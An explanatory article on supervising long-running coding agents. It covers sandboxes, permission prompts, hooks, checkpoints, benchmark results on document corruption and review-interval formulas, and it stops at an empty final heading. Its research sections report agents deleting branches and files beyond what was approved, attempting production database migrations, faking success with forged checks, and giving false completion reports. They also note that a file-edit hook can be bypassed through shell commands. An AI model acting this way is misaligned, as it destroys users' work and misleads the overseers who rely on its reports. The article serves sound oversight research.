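# Human oversight of long-running coding agents: manual checkpoints, automated hooks and how each fails

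## What supervising a long-running coding agent involves

A coding agent is a language model that plans, runs commands and edits files by itself to finish a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best-known products. Software is still the main use of Codex, but non-developers are now its fastest-growing group of users, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). These tools also write documents, search files and transform data.

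A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, and it can last from minutes to many hours. The person responsible for its output decides beforehand what the agent may access or change, chooses when work must stop for review, and checks the result. Together, these tasks are usually called "human oversight". The difficulty is mostly in deciding how much attention to give, because studying every step uses up much of the time the agent saved, while a supervisor who studies none of them learns of a mistake only after it has caused damage.

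### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for Claude Code. The software around the model first gives it the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a request for the software to carry out one action, such as running a command or editing a file. The software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads before responding again. The loop ends when the model produces a response with no tool call, which becomes the final answer.

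In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent first runs the tests and finds three failures. It then reads the file and its tests. In the third round, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth response is plain text reporting the fix. This task takes five tool calls, but a request to restructure a module and update its tests can take dozens.

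The model can act on files only by sending requests to the software, which holds each request before carrying it out, so a check at that point can still block it. If a request is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

In Anthropic's developer kit, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools. Users can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but there is no limit by default. When the model stops calling tools, the software labels the session a "success", and would ordinarily do so even if the agent had left half the work undone and reported it as finished.

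### Six hours and 400 contracts

In an invented example, a purchasing department has 400 supplier contracts as PDF files and wants each one turned into a structured record of 50 fields, such as the supplier's name, the start date, the notice period and the payment terms. It gives the job to a coding agent, which must also write the code that imports the records into the department's database. The session lasts six hours.

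The finished work contains 20,000 values. At ten seconds per value, comparing them all with the contracts would take a supervisor about 55 hours, so a complete check is impractical. Approving each step is hardly more practical. If the agent takes the contracts one at a time, opening each file and writing each record requires 800 tool calls, and work on the import code adds more.

A long session also fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Instructions, earlier responses, file contents and command outputs accumulate there from round to round, and a single big file can take thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). When the window is nearly full, the software replaces the session's earlier history with a summary, a step called context compaction. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that the summary keeps the user's requests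 and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

Suppose the supervisor's opening message told the agent to leave a field empty whenever a contract does not state the value. Around contract 150, the software compacts the session into a summary that includes the 50 fields but omits that rule. The agent continues from the summary, and the supervisor may see nothing wrong on the screen. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file named CLAUDE.md, because the software sends that file's contents again with every request. The main context window also fills more slowly if the job is split among subagents, which are helper agents that each start with a fresh context. But the main agent receives only each helper's final answer, which makes the work behind that answer harder for the supervisor to see.

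Whether an agent can do six hours of work alone depends on whether those hours are the agent's or a person's. The most recent figures use human hours and come from OpenAI's assessment of agents in its own research work, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 35% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 13% in March. Most of these tasks therefore still needed a person, and TechRadar adds that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial correction.

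The agent's own running time is a separate quantity, and in everyday use it has been far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Six unbroken hours would have been rare then, but are probably less rare now. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time in its research organisation for every human workday, which leaves each researcher with several days of agent work to supervise per workday.

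### Where a check can go

A supervisor can place a check before the task begins, before or after an action, at a milestone, or at the end. Controls differ in which of these points they cover and whether they require a person to be present.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and the supervisor has to set it up before the task begins. For the contracts, the supervisor could let the agent read the folder of PDFs and write to one output folder, and cut it off from the internet and the live database. In 2025, Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* described how Codex and Google's Jules went further by running each agent on its own virtual machine in the cloud, where it could not affect anything outside. But each new capability has to be configured, as Anthropic notes on its engineering blog, and any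 job that needs the network breaks the isolation.

A permission prompt asks a person to approve or refuse a single tool call. For example, before the agent installs a library for reading scanned PDFs, the session waits for the person's answer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. This produces many prompts over a six-hour session, and users approve nearly all of them.

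An allow rule reduces the number of permission prompts by letting a class of tool calls run without one, such as every run of the project's test command. The writer at Understanding AI often could not tell what Claude Code was trying to do or why, grew tired of approving commands, and gave blanket permission for many common ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of these rules permit much more than they appear to. A rule that allows any Python program allows nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

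A hook is a program that the agent's software runs automatically at a set event, such as before each file edit, to record, check or block an action without anyone present. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a short script that compares the path of the file about to change with a list of protected names. If there is a match, it blocks the edit and sends the model the reason. The purchasing department could protect its original PDFs that way. It could also run a hook after each new record to count the fields and flag any record that does not have 50. A hook applies its rule whether or not the instruction is still in the model's context, so it still works if compaction removes the instruction. However, a hook runs only at the events its author listed. Anthropic's script runs only when the agent uses the editing tools, so a shell command can still alter the protected files.

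Deciding whether an upload is acceptable takes judgement, unlike counting fields, so some products have an automated reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. If the agent tried to send the contracts to a public website that converts PDFs, the reviewer could block the transfer because the files are confidential, even if nobody had written a rule about that website. Recent versions of Claude Code use an automated reviewer by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users who keep this default therefore see few permission prompts, and their supervision shifts towards the plan, the milestones and the result.

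At a milestone, the supervisor can use a manual checkpoint, where work stops until a person has reviewed it and agreed to continue. For example, the supervisor might have the agent stop after 20 contracts, then compare those 20 records with the originals. If the agent has been confusing the notice period with the renewal period, only 20 records need correcting instead of 400. Claude Code has a built-in checkpoint for the start of a task, called plan mode. The agent explores the files and writes a proposal, and in most configurations it cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can also send the plan back for changes.

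Finally, supervising an agent involves being able to undo its work by returning to a saved state, which is a stored version of the files. Claude Code stores one before each edit, and pressing the Escape key twice brings up the option to go back. Anthropic's documentation calls these saved states "checkpoints", which is an unfortunate name because the agent doesn't stop for anyone to review its work. They also cover only files. If the agent has already imported 150 faulty records into the live database, restoring the files doesn't remove them.

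### What developers do when they supervise

There is not much research on how people use the controls these products offer. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers, all at Microsoft, let the developers explain what they did without giving them a definition of oversight, then sorted the answers into four forms of work.

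Control set in advance (the study's term is "a priori control") covers everything a developer configures before handing over a task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another participant kept the default settings. Several participants felt they had little real control over how an agent worked, and the study links this partly to their habit of relying on the prompt for each task and neglecting standing instructions. For the contracts, the sandbox and the rule about empty fields are controls of this kind.

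Joint planning, or "co-planning", takes place with the agent before it starts work. Developers drafted plans with it, split large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. One had learned from experience to keep some control, because an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. Developers found it hard to judge how much to spell out. For example, a purchasing manager knows what to record when a contract sets different notice periods for the buyer and the supplier, but an agent without instructions on this may handle it one way in March's contracts and another way in April's.

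Real-time monitoring means following the agent as it works and stepping in when needed, which the developers rarely did. Most never checked the agent's reasoning, and those who caught trouble midway usually noticed indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in did not always help. One participant found that the agent did not get back on track after he redirected it, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

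Reviewing the agent's work afterwards ("post hoc review") took up the largest part of the interviews. Developers read through the changed lines, ran tests or had another model assess the output, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They looked more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Code they had not written took longer to understand. After every correction, they had to read the code again because the agent might have changed something else.

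The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk, and most had generous budgets for running agents. The interviewers also asked about the time before, during and after a task, in that order, so the neat sequence of the four forms comes partly from the questions, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge.

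Task length matters more for long sessions. Participants working on production software usually gave agents tasks that took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, and the longest runs they mentioned lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is why so few people watched. A developer who will have the result in a minute loses very little by looking away. With the contracts, a misreading that begins at the tenth file can recur in the remaining 390 before anyone starts the review.

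## Errors that a long session can hide

An agent that misreads the notice period in 390 contracts has produced a wrong result, even though it broke no rule, damaged no file and made only ordinary edits that a supervisor would have approved. The same agent might also take a harmful action, such as importing half-finished records into the live database or deleting the original PDFs to free disk space, and the damage would begin as soon as the tool call ran. Blocking a tool call can prevent a deletion, but it doesn't help with a record that gives 30 days where the contract gives 90. That error may go unnoticed until the department misses a deadline to cancel.

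Many wrong results are silent errors, meaning they produce no error message and the agent does not report them. Harmful actions can also be silent, but they more often leave a trace.

### Harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which the company's agents misbehaved. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in git, a system for storing versions of code, and they can exist on the user's own machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent deleted the branches on the server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, an agent attempted to change the structure of a production database, one that serves real users, by running migrations. Anthropic does not say whether the migrations went through.

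Anthropic attributes both incidents to overeagerness, saying the agent was trying to help but took a step the user had not intended. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing. A more precise request, such as "delete my local branches", can restrain an overeager agent, but an agent that has mistaken the production database for a test copy will carry out even a precise request in the wrong place. Anthropic names two other causes: instructions planted in a file or web page that hijack the agent, and a model pursuing a goal of its own, which the company said it was not seeing in practice at the time. It does not report the number of incidents or sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

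*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes agents that, late in a long run and with their context filling up, cleared files or freed resources to keep going. An agent could do harm along the way and still have its task counted as solved.

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) documents, from the project's own logs, a case in which an agent deleted files without approval. The researchers had approved the deletion of one batch of files belonging to a file-synchronisation program. The agent then deleted more such files in two rounds without asking, despite a rule that it must not undo changes on its own. A flag in the log marked one of the two checks, but the agent had recorded the other as "yes", and the researchers found the unapproved deletion behind it when they read every row. The case was mild, since synchronisation files may well be disposable,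 but the agent had in effect treated permission for one batch as permission for all of them. It could have recorded the same "yes" after deleting the original contracts.

### Why wrong results stay silent

An agent receives an error message when a command fails, but not when it enters a wrong value, because the software saves "30 days" the same way as "90 days".

Agents depend heavily on these messages. Software-engineering agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* overlooked the error in their reasoning traces in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of their tasks because a failing test or a crash exposed what they had missed. A notice period has no such test unless somebody writes one. Agents in that study also sometimes faked success, for example with placeholder solutions or forged checks, most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic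 check.

An agent's final report is a weak substitute for a test. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own code, classifies a sample of 2,157 final reports. The agent reported the work complete and mentioned no shortcoming in 52% of the steps that failed and 73% of the steps that passed. If half of all steps fail, such a report raises the chance that a step passed from 50% to only about 58%. In another 26% of failed steps, the agent named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes still available. A supervisor who reads the whole report would catch those. In many failures, the session already contained evidence of the defect, and the agent explained it away or stopped regardless.

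Some agents go further and invent the evidence. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, beginning at the point where the run could no longer recover. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created that situation deliberately by taking repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve and adding one of twelve obstacles, so that only outside help could restore progress. Across eight models and 19,371 runs, the agent had gathered enough evidence to show that it needed help in nearly every run where it did, yet a third of those runs continued until their budget ran out. Some agents tried unwanted workarounds or claimed a success that the record did not support, and every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Being stuck therefore raises the risk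 of both harmful actions and false reports. If a dozen of the 400 contracts were illegible scans, the supervisor would want a list of them, but a stuck agent might fill in plausible values instead.

A report can also be false when the work is sound. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that after a successful task, the agent may misdescribe what it observed or what the files contain. It also cites an analysis of developers' conversations with agents, in which developers complained that agents claimed to have done things they had not. For example, the contract records could be correct even if the agent falsely said it had compared them all with the originals.

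In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 41% said they often saw an agent claim completion while parts were missing or broken. Over-engineered solutions were equally common, and 39% often received output that was plausible but incorrect. 37% often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% reported losing progress after unexpected context resets. These figures reflect developers' impressions and cover only the problems they noticed.

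### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage to documents

Researchers can't count unnoticed errors without knowing what the correct document looks like. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a way to determine this for long editing jobs. The Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles and recipes, and ran 19 models on it.

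The benchmark contains 310 work environments. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the tasks do not require. The researchers paired every edit with its reverse. In one accounting task, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage, and nobody has to write a reference answer.

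One such round trip counts as two interactions. The researchers chained ten of them into a workflow of 20 interactions, cycling through the different edits and starting each round trip from whatever the previous one had left. The model has no memory of earlier sessions. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ),

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as a percentage.

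The researchers wrote a separate program to measure similarity in each domain. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't change it. The researchers also tested whether GPT 5.4 could do the scoring. When the two documents were similar in length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the domain scores. Models used as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals, and a hurried human reader might easily make the same mistake.

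All 19 models damaged the documents, and the average loss after 20 interactions was 50%. The three best lost about 25%:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
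| Average of the three | 95.1 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 47.7% |

Results varied greatly by domain. In Python, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues regard a model as ready for delegated work in a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains.

The programs give different weights to different parts of a document, so a 25% loss does not mean that one value in four, or 5,000 of the 20,000 in the contract records, would be wrong.

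### Why the average loss per edit misleads

If a document kept the same share r of its content in every interaction, a 25% loss over 20 interactions would mean that r²⁰ = 0.75, so r ≈ 0.986, a loss of about 1.4% per interaction. A supervisor who assumed this steady rate would expect slight damage throughout the work, and would expect to find some by checking almost any part of it.

The actual losses were much more uneven. The models preserved nearly everything in many round trips, then typically lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure, and such failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drops added up to an average of 22 points per run, with 19 from critical failures and about 3 from smaller losses. Only 38% of its runs had a critical failure, so those runs lost an average of roughly 50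 points to critical failures.

The chance of a critical failure in any one round trip is low. If it were constant, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% chance of at least one critical failure over ten round trips would correspond to about one failure in every 21 round trips. A supervisor who inspected one round trip at random would usually find little wrong and might conclude that the model was reliable.

For the same reason, good early results are weak evidence of later performance. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

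### Document length, tools and kinds of damage

Longer documents degraded more. Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 documents of about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in five domains, with the same edits at each size. After 20 interactions, the shortest documents scored 91.4 and the longest 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions but 3.6 points after 20. A single file holding all 20,000 contract values would be longer than any document in this test.

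Scores continued to fall as workflows grew longer, though at a slowing rate, and GPT 5.4 dropped below 60% by the hundredth interaction. Removing irrelevant material raised the same model's score after 20 interactions from 71.5 to 77.8.

Final scores were about 20 points higher when the researchers repeated one edit and its reverse throughout a workflow than when they rotated through different edits. This is somewhat reassuring for the contracts, where the agent performs one operation 400 times and creates each record from its own PDF, so an error in one record does not pass into the next through the file. The compounding would apply if the agent then reworked the combined file repeatedly, for example to convert the dates, then split it by supplier, then merge it back.

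The models in the main experiment also had no tools and had to write out the edited files in full, whereas a coding agent can change one line and leave the rest alone. To test whether this explained the damage, the researchers gave four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code. Their scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models had to process two to five times as much input, and they often still rewrote files directly instead of using code. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for the older GPT 4.1. Laban and colleagues describe their setup as basic, so a commercial coding agent might perform differently.

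Stronger models also damaged documents in a less visible way. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss in the two weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was content that was still there but wrong. The field-counting hook would flag a missing field but not a wrong notice period.

Some edits looked finished although the model had done only part of what the instruction asked. GPT 5.4, acting as judge, classified 16.7% of the edits it examined this way. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the benchmark's scores may overstate how well the models did the work they were given.

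### How far the 25% figure still holds

In May 2026, Microsoft Research responded to discussion of the paper with a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Microsoft Research calls DELEGATE-52 a deliberate stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that it does not measure whether users got what they wanted. The reported loss is roughly 19–34% for strong models, and under 1% for Python. Microsoft Research adds that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, which is plausible, but does not measure how much they help.

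The figure also describes models from early 2026 and before. GPT 4o, the oldest GPT model in the comparison, scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. With progress that fast, today's best models probably lose less than 25% on the same test, but neither the paper nor the clarification has scores for newer models, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

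*DocOps* (July 2026), a later benchmark that tests agents on complex document operations, found the same sorts of error. Agents often made edits that looked right locally but lost track of the document as a whole. After a series of changes to the pages of a PDF, for instance, the finished file still contained outdated or misplaced parts. Their most common failure was accepting output that looked right without checking that it worked as intended. They also damaged underlying structure, including formulas and validation rules, to complete edits. If an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with the number it currently produces, the sheet looks the same until someone changes an input and the total doesn't update.

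## Choosing where a person must check the work

A supervisor can decide before a long session starts where the agent must stop for a person to check its work. The other options are to check at random moments, when the supervisor can easily miss the few large failures that cause most of the damage, or to wait until the end, when the supervisor must find every failure and the agent has built hours of later work on the first.

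In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) measured how much time such stops save. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Most runs contained a planted error. Participants confirmed the agent's work either only at the end or also at points along the way. When they found an error, they had to locate the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there.

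Intermediate checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. These were four-minute tasks with a scripted agent, so the percentages probably don't apply to a six-hour session. Checks should still save more time after early errors, because an early mistake leaves more work to redo.

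### Placing the checkpoints

The supervisor first splits the task into parts that can be tested separately. In the contract job, these are extracting the records, writing the import code, and running the import. The department can compare the records with the PDFs before any import code exists, and can try the code on a few made-up records in a copy of the database. If the agent did everything in one go, a wrong date in the database could come from either the extraction or the code.

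A developer writing on the blog of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes using manual checkpoints with GitHub Copilot on a small messaging library. One new feature had four milestones: the core function, a wrapper for a user-interface framework, an updated demonstration, and final tests with documentation. Each had to be small enough to review in one sitting and had to leave the code working. The agent also stopped after every test, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement can write incorrect code and a test that accepts it. The developer thinks mature projects can skip these smaller stops. This is one person's experience with one small project.

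Next, the supervisor marks the steps that restoring a saved state cannot undo, such as sending an email or importing records into the live database. Each of these steps needs a manual checkpoint immediately before it, however well the agent has done so far. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying such mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. Anthropic now recommends an automated reviewer for most work but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

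The supervisor then reads the agent's plan and approves it or sends it back. This is also the time to settle anything the instructions leave open. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of a clarification changes during a long run. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, as the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 78% back to the baseline. Clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Agents that received either kind of clarification after that did worse than agents that never asked.

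In a six-hour session, 10% is 36 minutes. The purchasing department should decide before the agent starts whether the records should describe each contract as signed or as later amended, because that is a question about the goal. The department can wait longer to say which folder holds the amendments.

Each milestone also needs a saved state that a person has accepted. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, told IBM's magazine that he lets agents write entire code bases unattended but always makes the git commit himself. A commit stores a version of the files in the project's history, so his habit combines a manual checkpoint with a saved state. But on new projects, his first commit contains the agent's unedited code, which he works through piece by piece afterwards. A supervisor who does the same should label the saved states that someone has reviewed.

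Finally, the supervisor writes down what ends the session, since the software's "success" label shows only that the model stopped. For the contracts, the session could end when there are 400 entries, each containing either a record with 50 fields or the reason the contract was unreadable. It should end early if the agent reaches a spending limit or if more than ten contracts in a batch are unreadable.

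A written instruction to stop is a weak checkpoint, because the agent may ignore it. The Thoughtworks developer found that the agent did not reliably follow the project's instruction file and sometimes marked a milestone as done without updating the other documents. Withholding whatever the agent needs for the next part is safer. The department can put only the first 20 PDFs in the agent's folder and keep the password for the live database to itself. If it has to rely on an instruction, it can check the number of records and their time stamps to see whether the agent continued past the stop.

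### When developers want to be asked

When Wu and colleagues asked developers where an agent should pause and check in, 65% said before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said when instructions are ambiguous. But only 34% had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, while 65% had done so because it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested.

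Developers tended to want check-ins at the points where they had seen agents go wrong. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when an agent used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Among those who had seen agents change too much, 59% wanted to hear about departures from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. These are stated preferences, and the survey did not test whether such check-ins would have caught the errors.

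The survey results are also a reason for teams to choose checkpoints together. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of activity accounted for only 2%. If each developer decides alone, one may carefully check a change to production code while another lets a similar change through unchecked.

A smaller survey in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) had similar results. Of the 21 software engineers surveyed, nearly all with at least eight years of experience, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review.

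People can still prefer checkpoints in the wrong places. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted fewer checks on tasks that looked easy, and many considered the shopping cart task trivial even though agents often failed at it. A record of past errors is a better guide to where an agent needs checking.

### An agent that learns when to ask

After their survey, Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent designed to use such a record. It adjusts how often it prompts its developer based on what the developer has approved, refused or corrected before.

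Software outside the language model first enforces hard constraints on every proposed action. These are fixed rules such as "never write to this folder". If no rule applies, a small statistical model scores the action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it affects, past approvals and refusals, and the language model's confidence. In the researchers' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary, and below 0.20 Hedwig stopped and required a person's approval. The statistical model updates after each decision, so several refusals on one file make Hedwig require approval more often for similar changes there.

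Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. They trained Hedwig on invented histories of a cautious and a permissive developer, and gave Claude Code written rules stating the same preferences. They used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge which changes called for a check-in. It selected four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one.

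For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and caught all four changes that warranted a check-in. Claude Code asked about two of them but missed the other two, although its rules explicitly told it to ask about changes of that kind. For the permissive developer, Hedwig made four unnecessary check-ins and Claude Code never asked. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, ran each condition once and involved no real users. It illustrates a trade-off between missed and needless check-ins, and gives another reason not to rely on an instruction file to make an agent stop at an important point.

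The larger doubt is whether Hedwig learns from reliable signals. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If many of those approvals are reflexive, a system trained on them would learn to stop asking. In the demonstration, Hedwig also came to favour changes in which the language model was confident, but that confidence would be a poor guide when the model is wrong. Hedwig does not yet consider whether an action is reversible, so the supervisor would have to protect irreversible steps with hard constraints.

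### Approving the plan

People seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan appears before work begins, covers the whole task and gives the reader something to disagree with. It is also easy to send back.

The 39% rejection rate does not measure how accurately users judge plans, because Anthropic does not report how many plans were faulty or which ones users rejected. If 39% of plans had a serious fault, users might have rejected exactly those, or they might have rejected plans at random and let about 61% of the faulty ones through. Some rejections probably involved no fault, because seeing a plan can make a user realise that they want something else. In a controlled test of permission prompts, people missed most of the dangerous commands, but Anthropic reports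 no equivalent test for plans.

Even a good plan describes only what the agent intends to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work, and treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One said that he looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. Reading a plan is quicker than reading code, but it can replace reading the code only if the agent followed the plan.

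Agents often need help to follow a plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, with four models and eight variations of the plan. Giving the agent a standard plan helped it fix more bugs, and repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations. The agent did worse with a poor plan than with none, so a supervisor who carelessly approves a poor plan may get worse results than one who never asks for a plan.

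The approved plan might tell the agent to read every contract together with its amendments. If the agent stops opening the amendments after contract 150, the plan won't show it. The supervisor can notice this at a milestone by picking a few amended contracts and checking in the session's record whether the agent opened the amendments too.

### How long to let the agent run between reviews

A calculation with invented inputs illustrates what determines a sensible interval between reviews. Suppose the agent works for t hours between reviews, each review takes C hours, and the agent makes L errors per hour. Reviews then take C/t hours per hour of agent work.

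When a review finds an error, the supervisor returns to the last saved state and the agent redoes the whole interval. If errors are rare, the chance of one in an interval is about L·t. Redoing the interval takes t hours, so the expected loss is L·t² per interval, or L·t per hour of work. Together:

cost per hour = C/t + L·t.

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and infrequent ones the second. The total is lowest when its derivative, −C/t² + L, is zero, which gives

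t = √(C/L).

If each review takes ten minutes (C = 1/6) and the agent makes one error every two hours (L = 1/2), the interval between reviews, t, is 0.58 hours, or about 35 minutes. Reviews and repeated work then each take about 17 minutes per hour of agent work. Because of the square root, the interval only halves if errors become four times as frequent.

Young's formula is a similar rule that computer engineers use to decide how often to save the state of a long calculation. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives it in a form equivalent to √(2C/L). The 2 arises because an interruption noticed immediately destroys, on average, half an interval of work. In the illustration, an error stays hidden until the next review, so the whole interval is lost and the 49 minutes given by Young's formula would be too long.

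The 35-minute figure assumes that errors occur independently and at a constant rate, that every review finds all of them, and that a review takes ten minutes however much work there is to check. It also assumes that returning to the saved state undoes everything, and that an hour of the agent's time costs as much as an hour of the supervisor's.

Real reviews miss some errors. Suppose each review catches half of the errors still present, and later reviews re-examine earlier work. An error is then found, on average, at the second review after it occurs, and twice as much work is lost. The second term becomes 2L·t, and the best interval falls to about 24 minutes. This assumes that the supervisor keeps older saved states and can work out when the error began, and that re-examining earlier work adds nothing to the ten minutes. If reviews covered only new work, the missed errors would stay in the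 result, and the formula would not include them because it measures only time.

Agent time is usually cheaper than human time, which favors a longer interval between reviews. If an agent hour costs a tenth of a human hour and reviews again catch every error, repeated work counts for a tenth as much and the interval rises from 35 to about 110 minutes. But an interval would then contain 0.9 errors on average, so the assumption that errors are rare no longer holds. The agent would often make another error while redoing the work, and the supervisor would have to review the work again.

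Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version that includes these repeated failures. Written in hours, it is

t = ½(√(C² + 4C/L) − C).

This gives an interval of 30 minutes instead of 35. For the cheap agent, C must be converted into the agent's time, so a ten-minute review counts as 100 minutes and the interval is about 70 minutes instead of 110.

Zhao and colleagues tested their law with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got about 5% of steps wrong. They set a check to cost 1, 4 or 16 times as much as a model call. Of the intervals between checks that they tried, the cheapest were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. However, a program that always knew the right answer did the checking, and no human reviewer always knows it. Error rates also varied sharply within a chain, contrary to the assumption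 of a constant rate.

They also show that if the time a check takes grows in direct proportion to the work it covers, the best policy is to check every step. Most reviews have a fixed part, such as remembering the task and finding the files, and a part that grows with the amount of work. In the simple formula, only the fixed part of the review time affects the interval between checks. A supervisor who can resume a review quickly should therefore check more often.

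Checking at equal intervals wastes attention when some steps are riskier than others. The scheduling method of Zhou and colleagues gives each step its own chance of success and works backwards from the end to find the checkpoints that minimise expected time. In their five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85–90%. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best checkpoints are after steps 2, 3 and 5. For the contracts, this favours an extra check when the agent reaches a new type of document or has just compacted its context.

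### A schedule for the 400 contracts

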